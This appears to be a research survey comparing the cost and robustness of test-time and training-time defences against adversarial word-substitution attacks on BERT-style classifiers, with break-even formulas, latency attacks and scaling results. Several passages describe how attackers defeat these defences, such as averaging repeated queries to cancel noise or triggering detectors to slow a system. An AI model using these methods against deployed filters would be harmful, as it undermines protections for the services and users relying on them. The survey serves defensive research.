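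A voting defence that classifies n copies of the input needs n forward passes. SAFER used 16 copies in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, so it should take about 16 times as long as plain BERT. The IMDB timing gives a factor of 23.6, which would fit 24 copies, or 16 copies plus the time to make them. But *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) lists SAFER as no slower than an undefended model. That is possible only if the program classified a single copy, or if the hardware had enough spare capacity to absorb the extra copies. A reported slowdown for a voting defence is therefore hard to interpret without n.

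RanMASK takes as long as SAFER and did much worse on IMDB. On AG's News it did better, with 54.6% accuracy under TextFooler compared with 46.7% for SAFER. To get that result, RanMASK hid 90% of the words, which leaves four words of a 40-word story, and clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.1%. When Hoang and colleagues hid only 30%, clean accuracy rose to 93.5%, but accuracy under attack fell to 24.1%, below the 36.8% of undefended BERT.

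RSMI, the method of Moon and colleagues, tries to save passes by voting in two rounds:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each word vector, treating the model's own answer as the correct label.
2. Hide the two to four words with the largest gradients, since an attacker is likely to have changed words that matter.
3. Classify the result five times, each time with fresh random noise in three or four of the model's layers, and take a vote.
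4. If a statistical test finds the vote indecisive, make 50 more versions, each hiding a random selection of high-gradient words, and vote again.

With the paper's settings, the test in step 4 apparently requires all five votes to agree. The gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because the backward pass can skip the gradients for the model's parameters. An easy text therefore needs about 7 passes and a hard one 57. If a share s of the texts goes to the second round, the average is

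$$7 + 50s$$

On IMDB, RSMI took 12 times as long as DSRM, a training method that should add no time per query. By this formula, about a tenth of the reviews went to the second round. Moon and colleagues measured a smaller multiple of 3.5 with RoBERTa on QNLI, a set of paired questions and sentences.

They also tested RSMI without the hiding step, and in that form it was as fast as the undefended model. This shows what the extra passes achieve:

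| RoBERTa on QNLI | Time per query | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ×1.0 | 19.8% |
| RSMI, no words hidden | ×1.0 | 34.1% |
| RSMI | ×3.5 | 49.0% |

Training with noise produced about half of the gain without changing the query time, while the test-time step produced the rest and more than tripled the query time. With BERT on IMDB, accuracy was 5.9% without either, 34.9% after training with noise and 56.4% with both, so training with noise accounted for more than half of the gain.

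### What a certificate costs

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extend the kind of guarantee SAFER gives, known as a certificate, from word substitutions to word reordering, insertion and deletion. For each text, they classified 100 random copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to certify it.

The difference is so large because a prediction only has to find out which label is ahead. A certificate depends on how far ahead it is, and the estimate has to hold with high confidence, 99.9% in this case. Let p be the probability that a random copy gets the winning label. Even if all n copies agree, the most that anyone can conclude at this confidence is that p is at least

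$$p_{\min} = 0.001^{1/n}$$

For inserted words, Text-CRS adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the word vectors. The certified radius is the distance that an attacker may move the vectors without changing the answer. If the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_min, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\min})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 97.5% into 1.96. The radius grows slowly with the number of copies:

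| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64.9% | 0.38σ |
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

Zhang and colleagues observed that certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius. For inserted words, this happens because 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 3.81σ, even when they all agree (last row).

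Even the weakest certificate requires many copies when the vote is close. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that p is above one half takes about 230 copies if the true p is 60%, and about 24,000 if it is 51%.

At 3 milliseconds per pass, 100,100 copies take five minutes, so certifying the 500 texts that Zhang and colleagues sampled from each dataset would take 42 hours per model and noise setting. The owner of a deployed classifier can avoid most of this computation by certifying a sample of texts beforehand and using a small vote for live queries. The guarantee then covers the result that infinitely many copies would produce, and a vote of 16 copies will sometimes give a different result.

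The results are good within these limits. At the lowest of three noise levels, Text-CRS reached a certified accuracy of 89.6% and SAFER 86.4% against synonym substitution on IMDB with BERT. An undefended BERT had 91.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and a radius can also protect against less than its size suggests. With a radius of 2, BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those drawn from its fifty nearest.

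### Hiding words and filling them in again

RanMASK leaves gaps in the text, while purification fills them so that the classifier receives text closer to ordinary language. If "enough" is hidden in the altered review "This film offers enough delights and surprises", a language model can restore "many" or a similar word.

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) tested a defence of the same name on a BERT classifier. The defence makes 11 copies of each text and hides a random 30% of the tokens in each. A second BERT, trained to predict missing words, fills the gaps, and the classifier labels the results. This takes 22 forward passes, 11 through each network. Gietz and Kalita report no timings, but at 3 milliseconds per pass a review would take 66 milliseconds, slightly less than with SAFER. They tested only 100 IMDB reviews because long texts took too much computation, so a reported accuracy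 of 64% on these reviews has a margin of error of about nine points.

The results on 1,000 AG's News stories are more reliable, and they include three ways of combining the same 11 outputs: averaging the classifier's scores, reporting the share of copies that voted for each label, and giving the winning label a score of 1 and all the others 0. DeepWordBug is an attack that changes characters.

| MaskPure on AG's News | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under DeepWordBug |
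|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.9% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Average of scores | 95.6% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Share of votes | 95.6% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| Winner gets 1, others 0 | 95.6% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

All three rules need the same computation and have the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy under TextFooler differs by 30 points. As with SAFER's majority vote, most of the last rule's advantage probably comes from hiding the scores that guide the attack. The 53.5% figure is a better estimate of what purification does, and it is still 37 points above the accuracy with no defence. An earlier purification method by Li, Song and Qiu, which trained one BERT to do both the filling and the classifying, reached 34.9% in the same comparison.

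Gietz and Kalita also derive a certificate, but it doesn't seem to fit the version they tested. Suppose an attacker changes one word and MaskPure hides a share m of the words. The change disappears from a copy with probability m. Under the paper's own approximation, the certificate for a single changed word requires

$$p\cdot m > 0.5$$

where p is the probability that a random copy gets the correct label. Since p can't exceed 1, the defence has to hide more than half the words, and MaskPure hides 30%. The paper nevertheless lists a typical certificate of one changed word at hiding rates as low as 10%, which this condition rules out.

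A large language model could rewrite the whole text instead, but this would take much more computation. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 billion operations per token, by the rule of two operations per parameter. Reading a 215-token review and writing a new version of the same length therefore takes about 6 trillion operations, 128 times as many as BERT needs to classify the review.

### Detecting an attack and correcting it

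Purification processes every text. A detector can limit correction to texts that look altered, although it still has to examine all of them. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines detection and correction. The classifier first labels the text. The detector then uses four gradient methods to measure how strongly the label depends on each word. It passes each set of measurements to a small LSTM trained to recognise altered texts, and combines the four results. If the detector flags the text, a corrector replaces the most influential words with their most common synonyms, and the classifier labels the new version.

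Shen and colleagues report that BERT with TextShield's detector took 80 to 90 milliseconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card with a batch size of 8, about 3.4 times as long as without a defence. BERT alone took 20 to 30 milliseconds, and the detector added about 60. A flagged text needs another 20 to 30 milliseconds for correction and a second classification, apparently in addition to that total. If these times are for a whole batch, as the batch size suggests, BERT took about 3 milliseconds per text, in line with the IMDB timings, and TextShield took 10 or 11.

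The detector is faster than its number of passes would suggest. Each gradient method needs its own backward pass, and one of them, integrated gradients, adds up gradients at a series of points between an empty word vector and the real one. Four backward passes alone should take about 100 milliseconds at BERT's measured speed. The small batch may have left part of the chip idle, allowing some of this work to run in little extra time.

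Training TextShield's detector took about 60 minutes, not counting the time needed to generate its adversarial training examples. The detector needs 2,000 successful attacks per class, or 4,000 in total for IMDB. Yoo and Qi measured 17 seconds per review for TextFooler, and at that rate the IMDB examples would take about 19 hours to generate. This estimate is rough because the hardware differed and TextShield uses a mixture of attacks, but generating the examples probably takes far longer than training the detector.

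TextShield raised BERT's accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5% on IMDB and from 45.5% to 89.5% on AG's News. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 92.3% to 88.3% on IMDB and by less than a point on AG's News. SEM, which replaces synonyms with a shared code, reached 85.5% and 88.5% in the same TextFooler tests and needs only a table lookup for each word. On these figures, TextShield more than triples the query time and is one point more accurate than SEM on the altered texts.

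Both defences faced an easier test than the defences in the IMDB timing table did. Shen and colleagues appear to have generated one set of altered texts for each classifier and attack and run every defence on it, so no attack targeted the complete system of detector, corrector and classifier. Other kinds of attack were also harder to defend against. TextShield's accuracy on AG's News was 63.0% under BERT-Attack, even though its detector had trained on examples from that attack.

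### Changing the vectors inside the model

Textual Manifold Defense (TMD) moves a text's internal vector towards the region where the vectors of normal texts lie. This added 1 millisecond per review in the IMDB test, most of it spent finding the right point in that region. With RoBERTa, TMD was the most robust defence in the main IMDB comparison, with 66.4% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 63.6% for SAFER.

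AdvFooler adds a little random noise at each layer during a single forward pass, which makes TextFooler's ranking of words unreliable. Suppose deleting one word lowers the score by 0.10 and deleting another by 0.06. If each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attack ranks them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

The attacker then wastes model calls on unimportant words. On IMDB, TextFooler made an average of 439 calls per review against plain BERT and 2,759 against AdvFooler, about six times as many, and succeeded less often. AdvFooler adds little computation to each query the owner serves.

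AdvFooler needs no training, but it does need tuning. Hoang and colleagues increased the noise while limiting the drop in clean accuracy to one point. Adding the noise takes very little compute, but where they added it made a large difference to accuracy under attack. For BERT on IMDB, with noise at the output of each attention layer, accuracy under TextFooler was 49.1% when they added it only to the vector used for classification and 30.2% when they added it to every token's vector. For RoBERTa on AG's News, adding it to every token's vector worked better, so a developer may have to run attacks to find the best location for each model.

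AdvFooler also combines well with training methods. On IMDB, adding it to a model trained with FreeLB raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 28.9% to 50.3%, which matches SAFER in a small fraction of the query time. On AG's News, the combination reached 63.2%, compared with 49.9% for FreeLB alone and 50.1% for AdvFooler alone.

### The training that these defences need

Most test-time defences come with a training cost as well:

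| Defence | Work before deployment |
|---|---|
| SAFER | Train the classifier on texts with random synonyms |
| RanMASK | Train a new classifier for each dataset and each hiding rate |
| RSMI | Train with noise and hidden words, at 1.9 times the ordinary training time |
| Text-CRS | Train with the same kind of noise as in the vote |
| MaskPure | Fine-tune the word-filling model on each dataset |
| TextShield | Generate attacks, then train the detector |
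| AdvFooler | Choose the strength and location of the noise |

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on heavily altered texts. Hoang and colleagues tested RanMASK and SAFER on a normally trained BERT without voting. RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News fell to 0% under all three attacks they used. SAFER's accuracy on IMDB was at most 28.2%, whereas with its usual training and voting it was at least 43.1%.

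Strong noise can make training fail. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB with their highest noise level, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between the two labels. They raised it to 84% by training first with weak noise and then with strong noise, which requires an additional training run.

MaskPure, TextShield and AdvFooler do not change the classifier's parameters, so an owner can add them to a model already in use. However, MaskPure and TextShield each need a second trained network.

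### When latency rises less than computation

A graphics processor can classify several copies at once only if none depends on another's result. Machine time depends on the total number of passes, while latency is at least the time taken by the longest chain of passes that must run one after another.

| Defence | Total computation, in forward passes | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| AdvFooler | 1 | 1 |
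| SAFER, 16 copies | 16 | 1 |
| MaskPure, 11 copies | 22 | 2 |
| RSMI, first vote decisive | 7 | 3 |
| RSMI, second vote needed | 57 | 4 |

An idle machine can run SAFER's 16 copies in parallel, but MaskPure must fill in the masked text before classifying it, so its shortest possible delay is about two passes. As the machine gets busier, the delay approaches the time needed to run all the computation in sequence.

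The two measurements of RSMI are consistent with this. The multiple of 3.5 on QNLI is just above the longest chain for an easy text, probably because short inputs left room for the five copies to run together. The multiple of 12 on IMDB is closer to the average amount of computation. RSMI also makes waiting times uneven. If a tenth of the texts go to the second vote, the average is 12 passes, but one query in ten takes 57.

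Parallel hardware does little to speed up rewriting with a large language model, because the model writes one token at a time. Rewriting a 215-token review requires 215 sequential passes through a network much larger than BERT.

### Do the gains survive an adaptive attack?

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested image-classifier defences that adjust the input or the model for each query. Under carefully designed attacks, none was significantly more robust than models with fixed parameters, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. This result doesn't carry over directly to word-substitution attacks, which search in a different way, but tests on text have found some of the same weaknesses.

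An attacker can counter random noise by repeating each model call and averaging the scores. Averaging r calls reduces the noise by a factor of √r, so ten repetitions make the scores used to rank words about three times as precise. The main text of the AdvFooler paper leaves this attacker to future work, but in an appendix Hoang and colleagues report a test with the normal limit of 50 calls per word of text and with a limit of 500.

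| BERT, accuracy under TextFooler | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 36.8% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler, standard attack | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaged scores, normal limit | 70.2% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, averaged scores, ten times the limit | 41.0% | 41.2% |

With the normal call limit, averaging weakened the attack by using up its calls. With the higher limit, averaging removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG's News but only a fifth on IMDB. (The appendix gives 40.7% for the standard attack on IMDB, but the main results list that number for BERT-Attack, so it is probably a copying error.) Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value. That holds when the model's owner can count and restrict the attacker's calls, but not when the attacker has a copy of the model.

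An attacker with a copy of the model can also switch the noise off. Hoang and colleagues gave HotFlip the model's parameters and ran it on AG's News. Undefended BERT had 37.7% accuracy under this attack, and AdvFooler had 60.8% when HotFlip searched with the noise on. When HotFlip searched with the noise off, AdvFooler's accuracy on the resulting texts was 48.3%. In the same test, TMD had 44.2% and RanMASK had 85.3%. Each RanMASK vote uses only a tenth of the words, so it leaves out most of the harmful substitutions.

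Moon and colleagues averaged the model's scores in RSMI's second round for their main results, so that the attack could still use them. When they used a majority vote instead, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 56.4% to 77.2%. This gain may hold only against an attacker who relies on scores.

More copies can make a defence look worse. Moon and colleagues tested a simple model that hides two random words in each copy of the input and averages its answers across the copies. Attacks succeeded 77% of the time with one copy and 96% with 50, because averaging gave the attack steadier scores to follow. They conclude that random hiding had mostly disrupted the attack. When the model instead hid the two words with the largest gradients, without any random copies, attacks succeeded 83% of the time.

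All four defences also do much worse against MAYA, which rephrases whole passages as well as replacing words, than against TextFooler. On AG's News, MAYA reduced undefended BERT to 4.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 28.0% with TMD, 21.0% with AdvFooler, 19.8% with RanMASK and 17.0% with SAFER. RanMASK and SAFER take over twenty times as long per query as undefended BERT, yet they did worse than TMD and AdvFooler, one of which adds almost no time and the other a third.

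Random defences also give the attacker more than one chance. Moon and colleagues took texts that had fooled RSMI once and classified them again 1,000 times, and RSMI labelled most of them correctly in each run. But a spammer can send the same message repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%.

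## When does a test-time defence cost more than robust training?

Robust training takes extra computing time before deployment, and a test-time defence takes extra computing time on every query. The test-time defence takes more in total if the model handles enough queries before its owner replaces it.

Call the trained defence a and the test-time defence b. Over N queries each costs C(N) = P + T + Nq, so the totals are equal when

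$$P_a + T_a + N q_a = P_b + T_b + N q_b$$

Solving for N gives the break-even volume:

$$N^* = \frac{(P_a + T_a) - (P_b + T_b)}{q_b - q_a}$$

The break-even number of queries is the extra time needed to train the trained defence, divided by the extra time the test-time defence adds to each query. If training takes 10 hours longer and the test-time defence adds 36 milliseconds per query, the two defences add the same total time at one million queries. The test-time defence takes more total time beyond that point.

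Sometimes there is no break-even point. If one defence costs more both before deployment and per query, N* is negative and the other defence is cheaper at any volume. If both take the same time per query, the difference in their total cost stays the same at any volume.

The formula also treats the two defences as substitutes, which they may not be. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe both kinds in one statistical model that isn't specific to text. Their reactive defence infers the original input from one that may have been altered. In its simplest form, it compares the input with every training example, weighting each by the probability that an attacker would have changed it into that input. This requires keeping the whole training set in memory and going through it for each query. Their proactive defence does the work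 during training, after which prediction is fast. But Arce and colleagues prove that the two lead to different predictions, so robust training isn't equivalent to doing the reactive defence's work in advance.

### ASCC against SAFER

The following example is only illustrative, because it joins two studies that used different hardware. ASCC, which trains on blends of synonyms, added 89 minutes to each epoch when Yang and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB, or 106,800 seconds over their 20 epochs. When Hoang and colleagues ran the IMDB test set, SAFER took 1,772 seconds and ASCC 90. Over 25,000 reviews, that is about 0.067 seconds more per review for SAFER. The totals meet at

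$$N^* = \frac{106{,}800}{0.0673} \approx 1.6 \text{ million queries}$$

This assumes that SAFER's training takes no longer than ordinary training. If it took 10% longer, the result would fall by only about 1%.

The difference in hardware matters more. Ordinary training took 26 milliseconds per review in the first study, and a query took 3 milliseconds in the second. A training step therefore appears to take as much compute as nine queries, although the usual estimate is three. Slower hardware or longer texts in the first study could explain this. With the usual ratio, the break-even volume would be about 540,000 queries. A filter that handles a million messages a day would pass either figure within two days.

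ASCC would then take less computing time, but it gives much weaker protection. In the tests by Hoang and colleagues, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 16.9% with ASCC, a third of what it was with SAFER. AdvFooler came close to SAFER, needs no extra training and took 77 seconds on the test set. It therefore takes less time than ASCC in both training and inference, however many inputs the model processes.

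A slow test-time defence soon takes more time than robust training if the training method is fast. FTML, which pulls the vectors of synonyms together, added about one minute per epoch, or 1,200 seconds in total. If FTML doesn't slow queries, SAFER's added time exceeds FTML's after about 18,000 reviews, fewer than the IMDB test set contains.

FTML and AdvFooler are harder to compare. With AdvFooler's measured overhead of 2 seconds for the test set, they break even at 15 million queries. If AdvFooler instead made each query take 1.5 times as long, as a later study found, they would break even at 800,000. When two defences take almost the same time per query, a small timing error can greatly change the break-even volume.

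### Training and query times from one machine

In that later study, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the defence PURE, measured training and query times on the same RTX 4090 graphics card, using BERT and the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

PURE changes what happens after BERT's last layer. At that point each token has a vector, and the vectors of a text tend to share one dominant direction. PURE finds this direction, called the first principal component, and removes it from every vector. If X is the matrix with one token vector per row and v is the dominant direction, with length 1, the step is

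$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv)v^{\top}$$

Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dominant direction is (1, 0), and PURE removes it, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). Wang and colleagues expect this removal to help because attacks can exploit a direction in which all the vectors are large. PURE then combines the remaining vectors into one for the whole text, using a form of attention with no trainable parameters. The classifier trains in the ordinary way with both steps in place, and both run again on each query.

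The last column of the table is the reduction in the relative loss of accuracy under attack, averaged over TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. Undefended BERT lost 96% of its accuracy.

| Defence | Training time | Time per query | Reduction in accuracy loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ×3.3 | ×1.0 | 10.8 |
| FreeLB | ×2.6 | ×1.0 | 12.1 |
| InfoBERT | ×3.8 | ×1.0 | 4.5 |
| TAVAT | ×1.6 | ×1.0 | 10.4 |
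| SAFER | ×1.1 | ×1.0 | 0.5 |
| DNE | ×2.5 | ×3.0 | 17.0 |
| AdvFooler | ×1.0 | ×1.5 | 3.7 |
| PURE, exact calculation | ×1.9 | ×1.5 | 13.7 |
| PURE, randomised calculation | ×1.2 | ×1.1 | 17.2 |

The gains in the SAFER and DNE rows come from the paper's main results. Its timing table reverses them, giving SAFER 17.0 and DNE 0.5. Someone swapped either the two gains or the two names. If it was the names, the two times are also swapped. SAFER's ×1.0 is suspiciously low in either case, as is the equally low figure that Moon and colleagues give. The times for both defences exclude preprocessing.

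Multiples from one machine allow a break-even calculation without seconds. If a training step costs three queries, then for E epochs on m texts

$$N^* = 3Em\,\frac{M_a - M_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where M is the training multiple and r the query multiple. For PGD and PURE the fraction is 2.1 divided by 0.1, or 21. MRPC has roughly 4,000 training pairs and training lasted four epochs, so PGD becomes cheaper after about a million queries. The true figure could be half that or far higher, because a difference of 0.1 between two rounded multiples could really be anything from 0 to 0.2. PGD also protects less. DNE protects about as well as PURE but takes longer in both training and use, if its times are right, so PURE is cheaper at any volume.

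PURE's gain may depend on how it calculates the dominant direction. The faster version estimates it from random projections. In a separate test on MRPC, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.2% with this estimate and 3.9% with the exact calculation. That test implies a gain of about 3 points for the exact version, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.7 points in the timing table. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictable results make attacks harder to construct. If so, an attacker might undo part of the protection by repeating each call and averaging the scores.

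### Retraining, sharing and idle machines

If the model is retrained monthly, ASCC breaks even with SAFER at about 1.6 million queries a month, or 0.6 per second. Test-time defences that need their own training, such as RanMASK, also have to repeat that training each month.

FTML can avoid repeated training because its word vectors can be reused. Yang and colleagues froze the vectors FTML had produced for BERT on IMDB and trained a new BERT on top of them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 79.7%, compared with 22.0% with BERT's original vectors.

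A purifier can also protect several classifiers. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) built one called ATINTER from T5, a text-to-text model. They ran TextFooler on the whole training set, saved the text after each substitution, and trained T5 to restore the original from every saved version and to leave unaltered texts unchanged. A purifier trained to protect BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2 also protected RoBERTa there, and it raised BERT's robustness on AG's News by more than 10%.

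At TextFooler's 87 calls per SST-2 sentence, attacking the whole set once costs as much as 29 ordinary epochs of BERT training. If k classifiers share a purifier, each has to carry only a k-th of this:

$$N^*_{\text{per model}} = \frac{T_a - P_b/k}{q_b - q_a}$$

T_a is the extra training time of the trained defence. Suppose a purifier takes 20 hours to prepare and adds 60 milliseconds per query. Compared with ASCC, it breaks even at 580,000 queries if it serves one model and at 1.5 million queries per model if it serves five. The break-even point can't exceed 1.8 million queries per model, however many models share the purifier, because sharing doesn't reduce the time per query.

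It is also uncertain how much protection that time provides. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of defences that corrupt an input and then restore it, found no published attack designed specifically for MaskPure or two similar text purifiers. ATINTER works differently, but Gupta and colleagues likewise tested it with standard attacks.

Test-time defences cost less when they run on hardware that would otherwise sit idle. At the measured speed, one machine running SAFER can handle 14 reviews a second, or 1.2 million a day. An owner who already has such a machine and stays below that volume pays little more than the electricity for SAFER's extra passes. If an hour on this machine is worth a tenth as much as an hour on the training hardware, the break-even volume with ASCC rises from 1.6 million reviews to 16 million. Once traffic exceeds 14 reviews a second, the owner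 needs a second machine and the cost jumps. Robust training can also use idle hours, though, and ASCC's extra 30 hours would fit into a few nights of low traffic.

### Defending only suspicious texts

Most queries are not attacks, so a defence can save time by leaving ordinary texts alone. ADFAR, the method in Bao, Wang and Zhao's *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021), adds a second output to BERT that estimates whether a text contains adversarial substitutions. If this output flags the text, ADFAR replaces about 30% of the words with common synonyms, starting with rare words because attacks tend to introduce them, and BERT classifies the result. A flagged text therefore needs two passes through BERT instead of one.

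Under the TextFooler attack, BERT with ADFAR had 66.0% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 16.9% undefended and 55.4% with SAFER. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 86.6% with ADFAR and 79.0% with SAFER, which alters every text. On IMDB the two defences were almost level under attack, at 89.2% and 88.1%. These figures are much higher than those from Hoang and colleagues' tests, so the attack settings must have differed.

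In general, the average time per query of a selective defence is

$$q = c + d + s\,r$$

where c is the time for the classifier, d for the detector and r for the repair, and s is the share of texts flagged. Suppose SAFER handles only flagged texts and the detector adds no time, as is nearly true of ADFAR's. If 1% of reviews are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, s is 2.9%. The average query takes 5 milliseconds instead of 71, and the break-even volume with ASCC rises from 1.6 million to about 74 million.

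That calculation leaves out the time needed to create the detector's training data. Bao and colleagues train their detector on TextFooler attacks. At the 17 seconds per IMDB review that Yoo and Qi measured, attacking all 25,000 training reviews would take five days, four times as long as ASCC's extra training. ASCC would then take less total computing time at any volume. TextShield's detector needs only 4,000 attacks, which would take 19 hours to generate and put the break-even volume at about 27 million.

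Selective defence also fails on any attack that the detector misses. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which extends ADFAR, reports that a simple detector finds several kinds of attack with a high F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. This score depends on how common attacks are in the test. If only one text in a thousand is an attack, the detector in the example above would still flag 2.1% of all texts, and about 96% of those flagged would be harmless.

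### Deadlines and deliberate slowdown

A strict time limit can rule out a defence whatever its total cost. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, give a formula for when slowing one stage of a system makes the whole system late. If a response normally takes time W, the classifier accounts for a share f of it and the deadline is D, the response is late when the classifier becomes slower by a factor A with

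$$A > 1 + \frac{D/W - 1}{f}$$

Suppose a response takes 50 milliseconds, including 10 in the classifier, and the deadline is 100 milliseconds. The classifier can then take up to 60 milliseconds, six times as long as it does now. SAFER with 16 copies can meet this limit on an idle machine but not on a busy one.

Gu and colleagues mainly cover attacks meant to slow a system down rather than change its answer. A defence is vulnerable to these attacks if it does more work on some inputs than on others. In the example with a detector and SAFER, a flagged review takes 74 milliseconds and an unflagged one takes 3. If an attacker fills a tenth of the traffic with texts written to trigger the detector, the average time per review rises from 5 to 12 milliseconds, even if the classifier labels all of those texts correctly. RSMI has a similar weakness because an indecisive first vote raises its work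 from 7 passes to 57.

The survey describes GateDrain, an attack on a system with the same structure. A small image classifier on a device answers when it is confident and sends uncertain images to a larger cloud model. Tiny changes to the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulation of a service near capacity, the attack increased the 99th-percentile waiting time for other users' requests tenfold. Text classifiers that save time on easy inputs are also vulnerable. One attack made BERT models that can stop at an early layer up to five times slower.

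An owner can limit how many inputs go to the slow stage, but the limit also hurts some legitimate users. A defence against GateDrain with an overall limit cut that waiting time from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the cloud then turned away 52.1% of legitimate requests from users without an account, up from 2.8%. In a text filter, suspicious messages above the limit would have to wait or go through without the extra defence, and an attacker could exploit the second option by flooding the detector first. SAFER with a fixed number of copies and AdvFooler with its single pass do the same amount of computation for every text of a given length, so their owners can budget for it in advance.

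## Do the same trade-offs hold for large generative models?

The largest generative models have more than a trillion parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as BERT, and they need a forward pass for every token they generate. Even a fairly small 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4.9 trillion operations to process a 50-token request and generate a 300-token answer, enough operations for BERT to classify 100 film reviews. Popular models also handle far more queries than most text filters, so per-query overhead matters more for them.

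The harm also usually differs from the wrong label that an attack on a classifier causes. An attack on a chatbot, known as a jailbreak, gets it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, such as requests for help with making a weapon. The attack success rate is then the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on this measure, so it means little without the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refuses.

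### Larger models as classifiers

Researchers can study the effect of size separately by replacing a generative model's last layer, which turns the model into a classifier. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this with models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included spam detection and IMDB reviews. Their main attack adds ten tokens to a text instead of swapping its words.

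Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computation an attack needs, also found no consistent benefit from size. It found that some later stages of training made models easier to attack.

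Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round, the program attacks 200 texts with the current model as the target and trains on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some ordinary. The attack takes 8 search steps per text in the first round and 64 in the last. Each step tries 128 candidates and computes one gradient, which is equivalent to about 131 forward passes. The search therefore takes 210,000 passes in the first round and 1.7 million in the last, while training takes about 3,000. The real ratio is smaller, because the candidates differ only at the end of the text and the program can reuse its results for the beginning. But search still takes most of the computation, as it does for BERT.

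After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed level or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

Howe and colleagues found that a small amount of adversarial training already helped. After adversarial training equal to 0.001% of the computation used in pretraining, the initial training on general text, an attack on the spam task that had succeeded half the time succeeded less than 10% of the time. The Pythia models learned from 300 billion tokens, so this is as much computation as ordinary training on 3 million tokens. If an email has 300 tokens, that is 10,000 emails, compared with the 60,000 that the model processed during ordinary fine-tuning. The total computation is then about 1.2 times that of ordinary fine-tuning.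 Ivgi and Berant's fresh attacks made BERT's training at least 28 times as long on IMDB and BoolQ, but they attacked every text at every step. The much smaller increase here fits Yoo and Qi's finding that attacking a small share of the texts is enough.

Attackers can also spend more. Let D be the computation that a developer puts into adversarial training and A the computation that an attacker needs per text for a 2% chance of success. Howe and colleagues found that, roughly,

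$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, a developer would have to quadruple the training computation to double the attacker's. The attacker has the advantage in this sense, but A was higher for larger models at a given D. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually win if this trend continues, which is a long extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters.

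The protection also depended on where the attack put its tokens. All the models had been trained on attacks at the end of the text. When the tokens came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones lost more. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected.

On IMDB, training BERT, a small classifier, on random copies worked better than training it on stored attacks, but this result may reverse in larger models. Howe and colleagues found that training on random added tokens lowered the main attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained much less. They suspect that small models learn a simple rule for spotting odd endings, while larger ones need harder examples to improve.

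Training time doesn't closely follow model size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports training times for text-scoring models trained on a combination of four kinds of altered text. A BERT-based search model took 20 GPU-hours, a 0.6-billion-parameter ranking model took 160, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model took 36. The three tasks use different data, which evidently mattered more than size. Running the most demanding attack on one trained reward model took another 24 GPU-hours, two thirds of its training time.

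### Searching for prompts or shifting vectors

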